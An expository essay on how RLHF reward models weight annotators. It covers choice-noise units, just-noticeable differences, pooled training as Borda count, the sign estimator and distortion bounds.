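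Park and colleagues state translation independence with a separate constant for each person, but unless α = 0, their formula satisfies it only when everyone has the same constant. Adding c to one person's rewards multiplies that person's term by exp(αc). In the example with w = 1 and α = −1, C wins, and it still wins if we add 3 to everyone's rewards. If we add 3 to annotator 1's rewards alone, B wins. The common scale also matters, because multiplying every reward by k has the same effect as multiplying α by k. Dividing everyone's rewards by ten changes the winner from C to A.

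Both families predate language models. Blackorby and Bossert report that, for three or more people, similar axioms lead to power functions if the ranking must stay the same when everyone's utilities are multiplied by a common factor, and to exponential functions if it must stay the same when a common constant is added to them.

In both papers, each person's scale comes from the statistical model. Both convert reward gaps into choice probabilities using the same curve for everyone, with no β_i, so they assume that a unit of noise is worth the same to each person. Zhong and colleagues also assume that the coefficients in people's reward functions are of broadly similar size. A developer who adopts either family for its axioms therefore still needs a reason to think these assumptions make people's rewards comparable.

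### Separate models under one KL coefficient

Scale still matters when each user has a separate model. If developers tune every model with the same KL coefficient τ, the models of users with larger reward scales will change more.

Suppose τ = 1 and two users have fitted reward gaps of 1 and 3 in favor of their preferred replies. Tuning multiplies the odds of the preferred reply by e¹ (about 2.7) for the first user and by e³ (about 20) for the second. How much more often the model then gives that reply also depends on how often the starting model gave it.

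| Preferred reply before tuning | After tuning, with a gap of 1 | After tuning, with a gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 95% |
| 10% | 23% | 69% |

The difference matters most for people with unusual tastes. If the starting model rarely gives the reply a user wants, a reward gap of 3 makes the trained model usually give it, while with a gap of 1 the model still gives it less than half the time.

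Ana and Ben have fitted gaps of 3 and 1. If Ana cares three times as much as Ben, it makes sense to move her model further. But if they care equally and Ana chooses more carefully, the two models should move equally far, and hers instead ends up about four and a half times as far from the starting model as Ben's, measured by KL divergence. Setting τ = 3 for Ana would correct this by reducing the change in her odds to a factor of 2.7. However, the developer would have to know her β to know that she needs a different τ.

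## Can choice noise serve as a common unit of preference strength?

When nobody's β is known, the simplest course is to use the fitted rewards as they are. For a single shared model, the developer adds them up, and the total for response y to prompt x is

Σ_i β_i u_i(x, y).

This sum weights each annotator's utility by their rationality parameter, β_i. It is guaranteed to rank responses by total utility only if β_i is the same for everyone (the equal-noise assumption). Under this assumption, an annotator who chooses more consistently between two responses cares more about the difference between them, and annotators who choose equally consistently care equally.

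A developer could defend the assumption as a factual claim about annotators. Several economists have gone further and argued that a unit much like the noise unit is the right measure of how much people gain.

### Counting just-noticeable differences

Psychologists call the smallest change that a person can reliably detect a just-noticeable difference, or jnd. "Reliably" usually means 75% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 75% choice rate is a gap of log 3, or about 1.1 noise units. The corresponding gap in utility is δ_i = 1.1/β_i, so a more consistent person has a smaller threshold. If we measure each person's utility in their own jnds, we get

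u_i / δ_i = β_i u_i / 1.1.

Adding fitted rewards therefore amounts to counting jnds, apart from a factor of 1.1 that is the same for everyone. The argument for counting them runs as follows:

1. Each person fails to notice small enough differences, so their choices reveal a threshold.
2. For any one person, every jnd is worth the same.
3. A jnd is worth the same whoever experiences it.
4. The best option is therefore the one with the most jnds in total.

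In *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed that "Just-perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable". According to *Edgeworth’s exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025), he wanted to turn utilitarianism into an exact science based on evolutionary biology and psychophysics, the study of how sensations vary with physical stimuli.

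Edgeworth argued in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881) that just-perceivable increments of pleasure are equal. Suppose someone prefers one such increment to another. The preferred increment must contain more pleasure, but then it consists of at least two just-perceivable increments, which contradicts the assumption that it was only one. Edgeworth admitted that this was not a real proof. He compared it to the rule in probability that we should treat cases as equally likely when we are equally undecided about them.

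Edgeworth gave even less justification for comparing pleasures across people. The economist William Stanley Jevons accepted that people could compare their own pleasures but denied that anyone could compare the pleasures of different people. Edgeworth replied that both comparisons face the same difficulties, and he adopted equality between people as an axiom.

Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz gave the idea a more formal basis in 1952. They supposed that each person sorts the options into a finite number of levels, with neighbouring levels just far enough apart to distinguish. They required the social ranking to treat people alike, to favour any change that raises someone and lowers nobody, and to depend only on differences in level. With two people, equal treatment makes the levels (1, 0) and (0, 1) tie. Since only differences matter, adding a constant to either person's levels leaves the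 ranking unchanged, so a gain of one level for one person always cancels a loss of one level for the other. The best option is therefore the one with the highest total level.

*Bentham or Bergson?* (Ng, 1975) reached the same total from a condition about majorities. In a group of even size, if at least half the people prefer x to y and nobody prefers y to x, then x is better for society. An example with four people shows how this leads to a sum. Suppose persons 1 and 2 each gain exactly one threshold of utility, while 3 and 4 each lose one, so nobody quite notices. If the gains were slightly larger, half the group would notice an improvement and the change would be good. If the losses were slightly larger, it would be bad. As long as social welfare changes smoothly, the original change must therefore leave it the same. Now suppose 1 and 3 gain one threshold while 2 and 4 lose one. Welfare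 again stays the same, but over both changes 1 has gained two thresholds, 4 has lost two, and the others are back where they began. So one person's gain cancels any other person's loss of the same number of thresholds.

The most recent derivation is by Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*. Their main condition, Consistency, concerns changes to one person's goods while everyone else's stay the same. Society must prefer such a change if the person does, and must be indifferent if the person can't tell the difference. Society has its own threshold, δ_0, below which it ignores differences. When one person's gain just reaches δ_i, the change in social welfare must therefore just reach δ_0. This holds for every person and from any starting point, so for allocations that are whole numbers of jnds apart,

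W = constant + Σ_i (δ_0 / δ_i) u_i.

Halving a person's threshold doubles their weight. This weighting depends mostly on the requirement that society be no more sensitive than the person affected. Argenziano and Gilboa note that without it, society could count one person's just-noticeable differences (jnds) double. They also acknowledge that Consistency implicitly treats one person's jnd as equal to another's. Equality between people is therefore assumed through this condition and has not been observed in choices.

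In a 2024 comparison of the two results, Ng pointed out that Consistency makes sense only if people care only about their own goods. If a choice also affects others, we have to hold their utilities fixed instead, and ordinary consumer choices no longer give us all the information we need. This matters for a shared language model because a change to its default answer affects everyone who asks the question.

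### Noticing more without caring more

Argenziano and Gilboa support their rule with cases in which the people most sensitive to a difference also seem to need it most. A disabled driver may notice every extra 100 metres between the parking space and the door, while other drivers hardly notice. Someone who is starving notices ten cents' worth of bread, but someone who consumes $500 worth of goods a day probably wouldn't notice another dollar. A similar case in preference learning might be a blind user whose screen reader handles badly formatted answers poorly. That user would choose between formats very consistently, and would also have more at stake than most.

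But training can also make people discriminate more finely. Argenziano and Gilboa consider dividing two bottles of wine, one much better than the other, between a connoisseur and a novice. The connoisseur perceives many jnds between the bottles, so the rule gives the connoisseur the better one. They accept that this seems unfair, and suggest it seems so because the novice could learn to appreciate wine. In their two-period model, giving the novice some good wine early on can be worthwhile because the novice will then get more jnds from it later.

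This makes the example less troubling only if the novice can learn. If not, the connoisseur still gets the better bottle, even though we don't know that noticing more differences means enjoying the wine more. If a copy editor picks the more tightly written of two answers 95% of the time, and two casual users each pick the chattier one 73% of the time, the editor's gap of 2.9 outweighs the users' combined gap of 2. The editor may care that much, but years of practice at spotting loose sentences would produce the same numbers.

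Choice noise also depends on expertise. An annotator who knows contract law can quickly see which of two answers about it is better, while another who cares just as much may have to guess. Annotators may also get better at a task as they become familiar with it, or worse as they lose interest.

Even the percentage we use to define the threshold can affect annotators' relative weights. If all noise follows the logistic curve, a 75% threshold and a 90% one give the same relative weights. But if two annotators are identical except that one clicks at random on a fifth of the comparisons, the inattentive annotator gets about three-quarters of the other's weight with a 75% threshold and 64% with an 85% threshold. With a 90% threshold, the inattentive annotator gets no weight, because someone who clicks at random that often can never choose their preferred option 90% of the time, however large the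 gap.

Instability of this kind is common in real data. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in the PRISM dataset where the same person had rated the same exchange more than once. One annotator scored an exchange consisting of "Hello" and the model's friendly reply at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. It is hard to see what preference these scores could express, let alone how their spread could provide a unit of welfare.

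In a second dataset, where annotators rated how harmful prompts were, the more consistent annotators tended to give higher ratings (inconsistency and mean rating had a correlation of −0.65). When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. Part of the correlation may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Still, giving consistent annotators more weight would shift the result towards a stricter view of harm. Inattention doesn't fully explain the inconsistency, which persisted among annotators who passed attention checks.

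### Spelling errors and dangerous advice

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue against inferring importance from choice rates, even for one person. Suppose one pair of responses differs only in an obvious spelling error, while in another pair one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. People would pick the better response nearly 100% of the time in both pairs, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally important. Whitfill and Slocum ask how one developer should trade off improvements on different prompts, and they set aside the problem of combining people's preferences. Their objection therefore challenges the claim that a noise unit is worth the same across all of one person's choices.

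A defender of the model could reply that very different gaps may all produce rates near 100%. A hundred comparisons would probably look the same whether the gap was 6.9 or twice that.

It would help to have annotators compare the two flaws directly, by choosing between an accurate answer with a spelling error and a dangerous answer with perfect spelling, both to the same medical question. If both flaws had a gap of 6.9, they would cancel out and annotators would split evenly. Presumably almost everyone would pick the accurate answer, so the medical gap must be larger. But because this rate would also be close to 100%, we could learn little from it about how much larger.

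The reply also fails when the serious flaw is hard to see. If an answer recommends ten times the correct dose of an unfamiliar drug, an annotator who doesn't know the drug may choose at random. The fitted gap is then close to zero, far below the gap for a spelling error, although the annotator would care a great deal about the dose if they understood it. Choice rates here measure how visible a flaw is, and collecting more choices from the same annotator won't change that. Whitfill and Slocum propose asking annotators how much they would pay for the better response.

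### What the unit has in its favour

The noise unit has two advantages. We can estimate it from choices annotators have already made, without asking them to describe how strongly they feel or asking an outsider to guess. It also applies one standard to everyone, which Argenziano and Gilboa call "one person, one jnd" (just-noticeable difference). This prevents a developer from simply giving some people more weight because it likes their opinions.

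Applying one standard to everyone can still produce very unequal treatment. Edgeworth concluded that people with a greater capacity for pleasure should receive more resources. In *Mathematical Psychics* he used supposed differences in capacity to defend privileges of birth and talent, and of men over women. His conclusions show why it matters whether a measure really captures capacity to benefit. They don't discredit jnds as a measure, because he had not measured the differences he claimed.

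Using choice noise as the unit requires a value judgement, but so does every alternative. A developer who gives everyone the same range of rewards, for example, has decided that everyone's best and worst options are equally far apart. I think the noise unit is most defensible when annotators have similar knowledge and work under similar conditions, because differences in consistency are then more likely to reflect how much they care.

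### A tired annotator

Carla and Tom are choosing how a model should lay out its answers. Carla likes bullet points and Tom likes prose, but their utilities are otherwise the same, and both would be fairly happy with a mix. Carla is well rested and has β = 1, while Tom is labelling at the end of a long shift and has β = 0.2.

| | Bullet points | Prose | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla's utility | 4 | 0 | 2.5 |
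| Tom's utility | 0 | 4 | 2.5 |
| **Total utility** | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Carla's fitted reward | 4 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Tom's fitted reward | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| **Sum of fitted rewards** | 4 | 0.8 | 3 |

The mix has the highest total utility, but the unadjusted sum favours bullet points because Carla picks them over prose 98% of the time, while Tom picks prose over them only 69% of the time. With τ = 1 and a starting model that uses each layout equally often, the tuned model writes prose 3% of the time, compared with 21% if Tom had been rested. Tom's tiredness while labelling lowers his expected utility from 2.3 to 0.8. If he and Carla had liked the same layout, his tiredness would not have changed which layout ranked first.

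Edgeworth considered a related problem, that the same stimulus can feel different to one person at different times. He decided, with some hesitation, to count what the person feels. This makes sense for pleasure, since someone too tired to enjoy a concert gets less out of it. But annotators judge answers that they or others will read later. Tom's labels are less reliable when he is tired, but his tiredness doesn't make the layout matter less to him the next day.

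Now suppose that Tom was as attentive as Carla, with β = 1, but cares less about layout. His utilities are 0, 0.8 and 0.5, the same as his fitted rewards. The choices in the data are the same as before, but now the unadjusted sum is correct and bullet points have the highest total utility. A developer who assumes that Tom was tired will multiply his rewards by five and choose the mix. Tom gains 0.5, Carla loses 1.5, and total utility falls from 4 to 3. In the first case, failing to correct for noise also reduced total utility by one unit.

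The developer could ask Tom to repeat the comparisons after a night's sleep. If he then picks prose over bullet points 98% of the time, and his tastes haven't changed, his β was five times lower when he was tired. But this only compares Tom with himself, so to add his rested rewards to Carla's, the developer must still assume that the two are equally noisy when rested.

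## How a single reward model trained on everyone's comparisons weights people

Training one reward model on everyone's pooled comparisons weights people differently from averaging their separately fitted rewards. Suppose Ana and Ben each compare the short reply with the long one 100 times. Ana picks the short reply 95 times and Ben picks it 27 times, so it wins 61% of the pooled comparisons. The pooled reward gap is log(0.61 / 0.39), or about 0.45 in favour of the short reply. Averaging their fitted gaps of +3 and −1 gives a gap of 1. With τ and the starting model as before, the tuned model gives the short reply 61% of the time after pooling and 73% after averaging.

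The difference arises because pooling comparisons averages people's choice rates, which can't go above 100%. Once Ana picks the short reply nearly every time, a stronger preference for it barely raises the average.

### Ranking responses by their average win rate

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that training on pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, the average rate at which people prefer a response to the others in the set. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a model free to score each response separately. The result holds regardless of why people's choices differ. Annotator identity is one example of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model.

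The proof is short. Let P(y ≻ z) be the share of comparisons between y and z that y wins. When the pooled loss is at its minimum, a small change to r(y) can't reduce it, so the derivative is zero. This gives

Σ_z σ( r(y) − r(z) ) = Σ_z P(y ≻ z).

The right side is y's total win rate, and the left side is the total that the fitted reward predicts. If we replace r(y) on the left with a variable t, the sum increases with t. A response with a higher total win rate must therefore have a higher reward.

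Here are the win rates for the three annotators, whose rewards for short and long replies differ by six, one and one noise units. A policy compared with itself has a win rate of one half.

| | Against A (short) | Against B (long) | Against C (medium) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (short) | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 1.56 |
| B (long) | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 1.41 |
| C (medium) | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 1.53 |

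The pooled reward model ranks A first, although the Borda count of the annotators' rankings chose B. On a ballot, annotators 2 and 3 would each give B a full vote over A. In the comparisons, they pick B only 73% of the time, while annotator 1 picks A almost every time. If all three chose without noise, the win rates would match the ballots and B would come first. The result of pooled training therefore depends on each person's reward scale, even though training never estimates those scales.

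The ranking from pooled training also depends on the scale that everyone's rewards share, whereas a ranking by summed rewards does not. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user. One type assigns rewards of 6, 1 and 4 to three responses, and the other assigns 3, 9 and 4, so the second response has the highest average reward. When all pairs are compared equally often, pooled training puts the first response on top. If everyone becomes twice as noisy, which halves every fitted reward, it puts the second response on top. Shirali and colleagues prove that DPO depends on win rates in the same way, raising a response's probability relative to the starting model by more when its average win rate is higher.

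### The effect of which responses people compare

A response's average win rate depends on its opponents. Suppose a developer adds a second policy whose long replies nobody can tell apart from B's. Each policy now has one more comparison against long replies. C wins that comparison 58% of the time and A wins it 51% of the time, so C's total rises to 2.11 and A's to 2.07. Medium replies now rank above short ones, although nobody's preferences have changed.

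Halpern and colleagues point out that near-duplicates of this kind are common in generated text, because a model tends to produce many paraphrases of the same answer. One proposed correction gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours. The developer then has to decide how to measure closeness.

Comparing a response more often has a similar effect. In the example with two types of user, suppose the first two responses appear equally often and the third is rare. Raising the third response's share of the sampled responses from 2% to 4% switches the order of the other two. Collecting more data with the same sampling would not switch it back.

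Shirali and colleagues also looked for this effect in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated one reward function for Republicans, one for Democrats and one for people who leaned to neither party. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward; it was the first choice of Republicans and the second choice of people who leaned to neither party. The third of the four answers had the highest average win rate, although no group ranked it first. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability from some answers to others changed the winner. Because the rewards were estimated for groups, disagreement within a party is treated as noise.

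Shirali and colleagues describe the tendency to favour middling answers as a drawback, and illustrate it with summaries of different lengths.

| Equal thirds of the population | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefer short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Prefer medium summaries | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average reward** | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Pooled training puts medium summaries first, because they win slightly more than half of their comparisons with either alternative. Whether this is a mistake depends on β. If the people in the first two rows have β = 3 and the others have β = 1, the average utilities are 0.44, 0.56 and 0.44, so medium summaries are the best choice. If the people in the first two rows have β = 2 instead, medium and extreme lengths tie.

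### How much influence a decisive annotator gains

*The Sign Estimator* (2026), a paper on combining feedback from people who disagree, argues that pooled training gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. The effect is easiest to calculate when each person's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as accuracy and brevity. If φ(y) is the vector of response y's features and θ_i is the vector of annotator i's weights on them, which already include β_i, then i's fitted reward is θ_i · φ(y).

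Suppose the feature difference between two compared responses, X = φ(y) − φ(y′), is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix V. The derivation has three steps.

1. The pooled weights θ̂ minimize the loss, so its derivative is zero:
   E[ σ(X · θ̂) X ] = mean_i E[ σ(X · θ_i) X ].
2. For Gaussian X and a smooth function g, Stein's lemma gives E[ g(X) X ] = V E[ ∇g(X) ]. The gradient of σ(X · θ) is σ′(X · θ) θ.
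3. Applying the lemma to both sides and cancelling V leaves
   w(θ̂) θ̂ = mean_i w(θ_i) θ_i, where w(θ) = E[ σ′(X · θ) ].

Since w(θ̂) is a positive number, the pooled weights are proportional to a weighted average of everyone's weights. The derivative σ′ equals p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing a response. This is the variance of a single choice, so w(θ_i) is the average variance of annotator i's choices and is largest for someone who chooses at random.

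For example, suppose accuracy and brevity vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. One annotator gives accuracy a weight of 2 and brevity a weight of −1, and another gives accuracy 0 and brevity 1. Their average is 1 for accuracy and 0 for brevity. But w is about 0.14 for the first annotator and 0.21 for the second, so the pooled reward shifts towards the second, less decisive annotator and gives brevity a positive weight, nearly a quarter of its weight on accuracy.

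An annotator's scale is the standard deviation of their fitted reward gaps across the compared pairs. Their contribution to the pooled direction has length w(θ_i) times this scale.

| Scale | Weight w | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| Growing without limit | Approaches 0 | Approaches 0.40 |

As an annotator's scale grows, their contribution approaches 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, so pooled training does not ignore people with the strongest preferences. An early version of the paper wrongly concluded from the falling weight that it does. For any fixed pair on which an annotator has a preference, p(1 − p) falls faster than the annotator's reward weights grow, so their product goes to zero. But Gaussian feature differences always include some pairs on which the annotator is nearly indifferent. These pairs become rarer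 at the same rate as the reward weights grow, so the average product levels off.

An annotator with a scale of 5 therefore has about 1.8 times the influence of one with a scale of 1, compared with 5 times in a sum of fitted rewards. If the first annotator cares five times as much, a ratio of 1.8 is far too low. If both care equally and the first only reads more carefully, they should have equal influence, and 1.8 is much closer to that than 5 is. Pooling thus reduces the error from treating careful reading as strong preference, but only for annotators with large scales. An annotator with a scale of 0.2 contributes 0.05, about a quarter as much as one with a scale of 1, so an attentive annotator who becomes as tired as Tom loses nearly as much influence under pooling as in a sum.

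All the weights in this formula are positive, so if everyone prefers one response to another, the pooled reward also ranks it higher. This need not hold when the comparisons are not Gaussian. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem showing that a linear reward model can rank two responses in the opposite order to everyone's preference. The model fits all comparisons with the same few coefficients, and other, more influential comparisons can push those coefficients toward the wrong ranking.

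### A mild majority and a decisive minority

With a single pair of responses, the same cap lets a mild majority win. Suppose 70% of annotators favour an option by 1 noise unit and the other 30% oppose it by 3. The option wins

0.70 × 73% + 0.30 × 5% ≈ 53%

of the comparisons, and its pooled reward is about +0.10. The average of the fitted rewards is 0.70 × 1 − 0.30 × 3 = −0.2. Pooled training therefore favours an option that the average counts against. Even if the minority opposed it by 300 units, it would still win 51% of the comparisons.

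The average of −0.2 is an average of utilities only if everyone has the same β, so it doesn't establish that pooling has harmed the minority. If the minority has β = 3 and the majority has β = 1, both groups have a utility gap of 1 and the average is +0.4, so pooling picks the option with the higher average utility. Both assumptions about β predict the same choices. The option that pooling picks raises average utility whenever the minority's β is more than about 1.3 times the majority's.

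Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a case in which a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its users, most of whom have high incomes. The high-income users prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less often. This helps most users slightly but could leave poorer students without information they need to pay for college. We know these students have more at stake because we know what the grant is for, so we don't need to infer it from how consistently they choose.

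Pooling also loses information that separate fits would keep. Suppose every annotator has β = 1 and favours the option by 0.10 units. The option then wins 53% of comparisons, the same share as with the divided population, but its average utility is +0.10 instead of −0.2. If the comparisons are anonymous, a developer can't tell these populations apart, even knowing that everyone's β is 1. Halpern and colleagues explain that this problem arises with any nonlinear curve relating reward gaps to choice rates. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that relying only on choices from anonymous, varied annotators distorts the learned policy.

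Shirali and colleagues asked how much annotator information is needed to learn the average. They derived an approximate correction to DPO that requires a second comparison by the same annotator for each comparison in the data. If every type of user judges every pair, a suitable loss recovers the best policy given unlimited data, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. They proved that no loss that trains the policy directly can recover the best policy if it also uses the pairs on which types disagree. A developer who wants to use those pairs has to fit separate reward models first.

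Their reason for aiming at the average reward also rests on an assumption about scale. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums plus a constant give the same ranking for every set of rewards consistent with the data, which rules out max-min and the Nash product. But their choice model has no unknown scale β_i, so the data leave only each type's zero point undetermined. If the scales are also unknown, changing one type's scale can change the ranking by average reward too.

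### Counting choices instead of fitting their strength

*The Sign Estimator* proposes replacing the usual loss with one that is 0 for a comparison if the reward model ranks the chosen response first and 1 if it doesn't, regardless of the size of the reward gap. Minimizing this loss means finding the reward whose ranking agrees with as many choices as possible.

Each person's reward gap between two responses is the population average, t, plus a personal deviation. The method relies on these deviations being symmetric, so that +2 is as common as −2, and likewise for every other size. If t = 0, people with deviations d and −d choose the first response with probabilities σ(d) and σ(−d), which add up to 1, so the population splits evenly. Raising t makes everyone more likely to choose the first response, so it wins a majority exactly when t is positive.

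Under this assumption, majority choices show which response has the higher average reward. Pooled training can still get the ranking wrong, as in the accuracy and brevity example. The two annotators in that example deviate from the average by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the new loss would recover the correct weights up to a common factor, but the usual loss does not.

The population of 70% and 30% isn't symmetric around its average of −0.2, because the majority lies 1.2 above it and the minority lies 2.8 below it. Despite the negative average, the option wins 53% of the comparisons, so the sign estimator also favours it.

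The method can still work when β differs between people. If their utilities are symmetric around the same average at each level of β, the majority still prefers the response with the higher average utility. The method fails when noise is correlated with taste. For example, Carla is rested and likes bullet points, while Tom is tired and likes prose. Their combined choices favour bullet points over the mixed layout 60% of the time, so counting choices would produce the same mistake as adding their fitted rewards.

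Researchers tested the estimator on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. For 43,834 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data, the language model GPT-4o-mini estimated the probability that each simulated person would prefer one response to the other. The researchers fitted a set of feature weights to each person's probabilities and used the average across people as the correct weights. They then sampled individual choices from the simulated people and trained both estimators on them.

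| | Pooled training | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between estimated and average weights | 63° | 41° |
| Pairs ranked differently from the average | 12% | 8% |

The sign estimator also did better than a method that sorts people into two, three or five groups and fits a reward to each. When the researchers increased the variance between people's utilities twelvefold, disagreement with the average rose to 18% for pooled training and 11% for the sign estimator. The improvement is substantial, but an error of 41° is still large. The benchmark also accepts the simulated people's probabilities as given and uses the same β for everyone, so it can't show whether the estimator comes closer to average utility when some people are noisier than others.

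The 2026 paper adds tests on real human feedback, where the estimator predicted preferences more accurately than the standard method and several methods that model groups explicitly. However, people's utilities are not observed in such data.

The method is robust, but it is harder to train and needs more data. Its loss jumps between 0 and 1, which makes exact minimization impractical, so the researchers used a smooth approximation that they sharpened during training. In theory, the error falls roughly with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for many standard estimators.

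### How much average utility pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much average utility training on comparisons can lose in the worst case. They divided the highest average utility any policy could achieve by the average utility of the policy that training produces. The largest value of this ratio over all populations is the method's distortion. A distortion of 2 means that, for some population, the trained policy achieves half the highest possible average utility.

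The bounds below assume that every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that all users have the same β and supply the same number of comparisons. Because a user's utilities differ by at most 1, β is also the largest possible gap in fitted reward. The bounds apply when data are unlimited and β is large.

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per user | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |
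| Pooled training, including DPO | At least about β, and at most a multiple of β² | Grows at least exponentially with β |

If the method for choosing pairs tends to select certain responses together, pooled training with a KL limit can have unlimited distortion even when β is fixed. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to do well in comparisons against every other policy, has the best possible distortion bound, about β/2, in both columns.

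For any value of β, the exact lower bound with one comparison per user is

(β/2) (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

At β = 3 this is about 1.7, so for some population no method can guarantee more than 60% of the possible average utility. At β = 10 the limit falls to 20%. The worst case gets worse as choices become more consistent, because slight and strong preferences both produce choice rates near 100%. Noise helps to separate them, but only if it affects everyone to the same degree.

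These bounds require everyone to share the same β. Suppose half the population gains 1 from response y and nothing from y′, but chooses almost at random. The other half gains 0.01 from y′ and nothing from y, and always picks y′. The pooled comparisons favour y′ by about three to one, although y gives 100 times as much average utility. Replacing 0.01 with a smaller number can make the distortion arbitrarily large. All the utilities lie between 0 and 1, so limiting their range does not protect against differences in noise.

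### Influence from supplying more comparisons

The pooled loss is a sum over comparisons, so someone who supplies twice as many has twice the weight. If annotator i supplies n_i comparisons drawn from the same Gaussian distribution as everyone else's, the pooled weights are proportional to

Σ_i n_i w(θ_i) θ_i.

A person's influence can grow without limit as they label more pairs. Labelling ten times as many multiplies it by ten, whereas becoming more decisive can never double the influence of someone who starts with a scale of 1.

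Suppose Ana still judges the two replies 100 times but Ben judges them 300 times, with their preferences unchanged. The short reply now wins 95 + 81 = 176 of 400 comparisons, or 44%, so the pooled reward favours the long one. Ben's preference prevails once he supplies about twice as many comparisons as Ana.

Ben could also make the long reply win without doing extra work. If he and Ana each make 100 comparisons and he picks the long reply every time instead of 73 times, the short reply's share falls from 61% to 47.5%. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooled training can reward this kind of misreporting, giving an annotator who exaggerates more influence than one who reports their hesitation honestly.

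A developer who knows who made each comparison can correct for quantity by dividing the loss on each of annotator i's comparisons by n_i, the number i made. Each annotator then has the same total weight, but a comparison by someone who made only a few counts for much more than one by someone who made many. In MultiPref, each comparison by someone who made only five would count about 37 times as much as one by an annotator who made the average number, so one careless click could matter a good deal.

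## Estimating how noisy each annotator is

One way to limit the damage from careless clicks is to estimate how noisy each annotator is and give noisy annotators less weight. Since choices reveal only the product β_i u_i, this estimate needs an extra assumption. The usual assumption is that all annotators share a single reward and differ only in how well their choices follow it.

There are two standard models of this kind. In the rationality model, annotator i picks y over y′ with probability

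σ( β_i [r(y) − r(y′)] ),

where r is the shared reward. In the reliability model, every comparison has a correct answer, which annotator i gives with probability η_i. If q is the probability that y is the correct answer, annotator i picks y with probability

η_i q + (1 − η_i)(1 − q).

The table shows how often three annotators would pick the response with the higher shared reward. For the last column, q follows the Bradley–Terry formula.

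| Gap in shared reward | β = 1 | β = 1/3 | η = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 58% | 64% |
| 3 | 95% | 73% | 77% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 97% | 80% |

An annotator with a low β often gets close comparisons wrong but still gets obvious ones right. An annotator with η = 0.8 gets a fifth of even the most obvious comparisons wrong, like someone who clicks at random on 40% of them.

The reliability model goes back to 1979, when the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene wanted to estimate how often clinicians made errors in patients' records without knowing the facts. Their method alternates between inferring the facts from the records and estimating each clinician's error rates from the inferred facts. In 2013, Xi Chen and three colleagues extended the idea to pairwise comparisons. Their model, Crowd-BT, estimates a Bradley–Terry score for each item and a reliability parameter η_i for each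 annotator. Clinicians can make errors about symptoms because a patient either has a symptom or doesn't, but there may be no correct answer when people compare two replies from a language model.

### Comparing annotators on the same pair

Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, prove that if annotators share a reward, their choices on a single pair reveal their relative β. Suppose the better response is ahead by d. Annotator i picks it with probability p_i = σ(β_i d), so

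log( p_i / (1 − p_i) ) = β_i d.

Dividing one annotator's log-odds by another's on the same pair cancels d and leaves the ratio of their β values. If one annotator picks the better response 95% of the time and another picks it 73% of the time, their log-odds are about 3 and 1, so the first annotator's β is about three times the second's. We would need to know d to find the actual values of β.

Freedman and colleagues tested this on two simulated annotators with β = 0.01 and β = 1, rescaling the estimates so that the larger was 1. The mean squared error was 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. They call the procedure accurate, and it can distinguish an almost random annotator from a careful one, but an error of this size would matter if a developer used the estimates as weights.

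They also applied the model to COVID-19 tests, treating each test as an annotator. They used published accuracy figures to derive a β of 0.36 for a symptom survey, 1.32 for an antigen test and 2.54 for a PCR test. The shared-reward assumption is reasonable here, because whether a patient is infected doesn't depend on which test we use.

Noisy annotators can be useful when the reward is shared and β is known, because their occasional errors indicate the size of a reward gap. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) finds that asking a less rational annotator is often more informative than asking a more rational one.

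If people have different utilities, the gap no longer cancels, and the ratio of log-odds becomes β_i d_i / (β_j d_j), where d_i and d_j are their utility gaps. If one annotator cares three times as much as another about the difference between the options, and both have the same β, the first will appear three times as rational.

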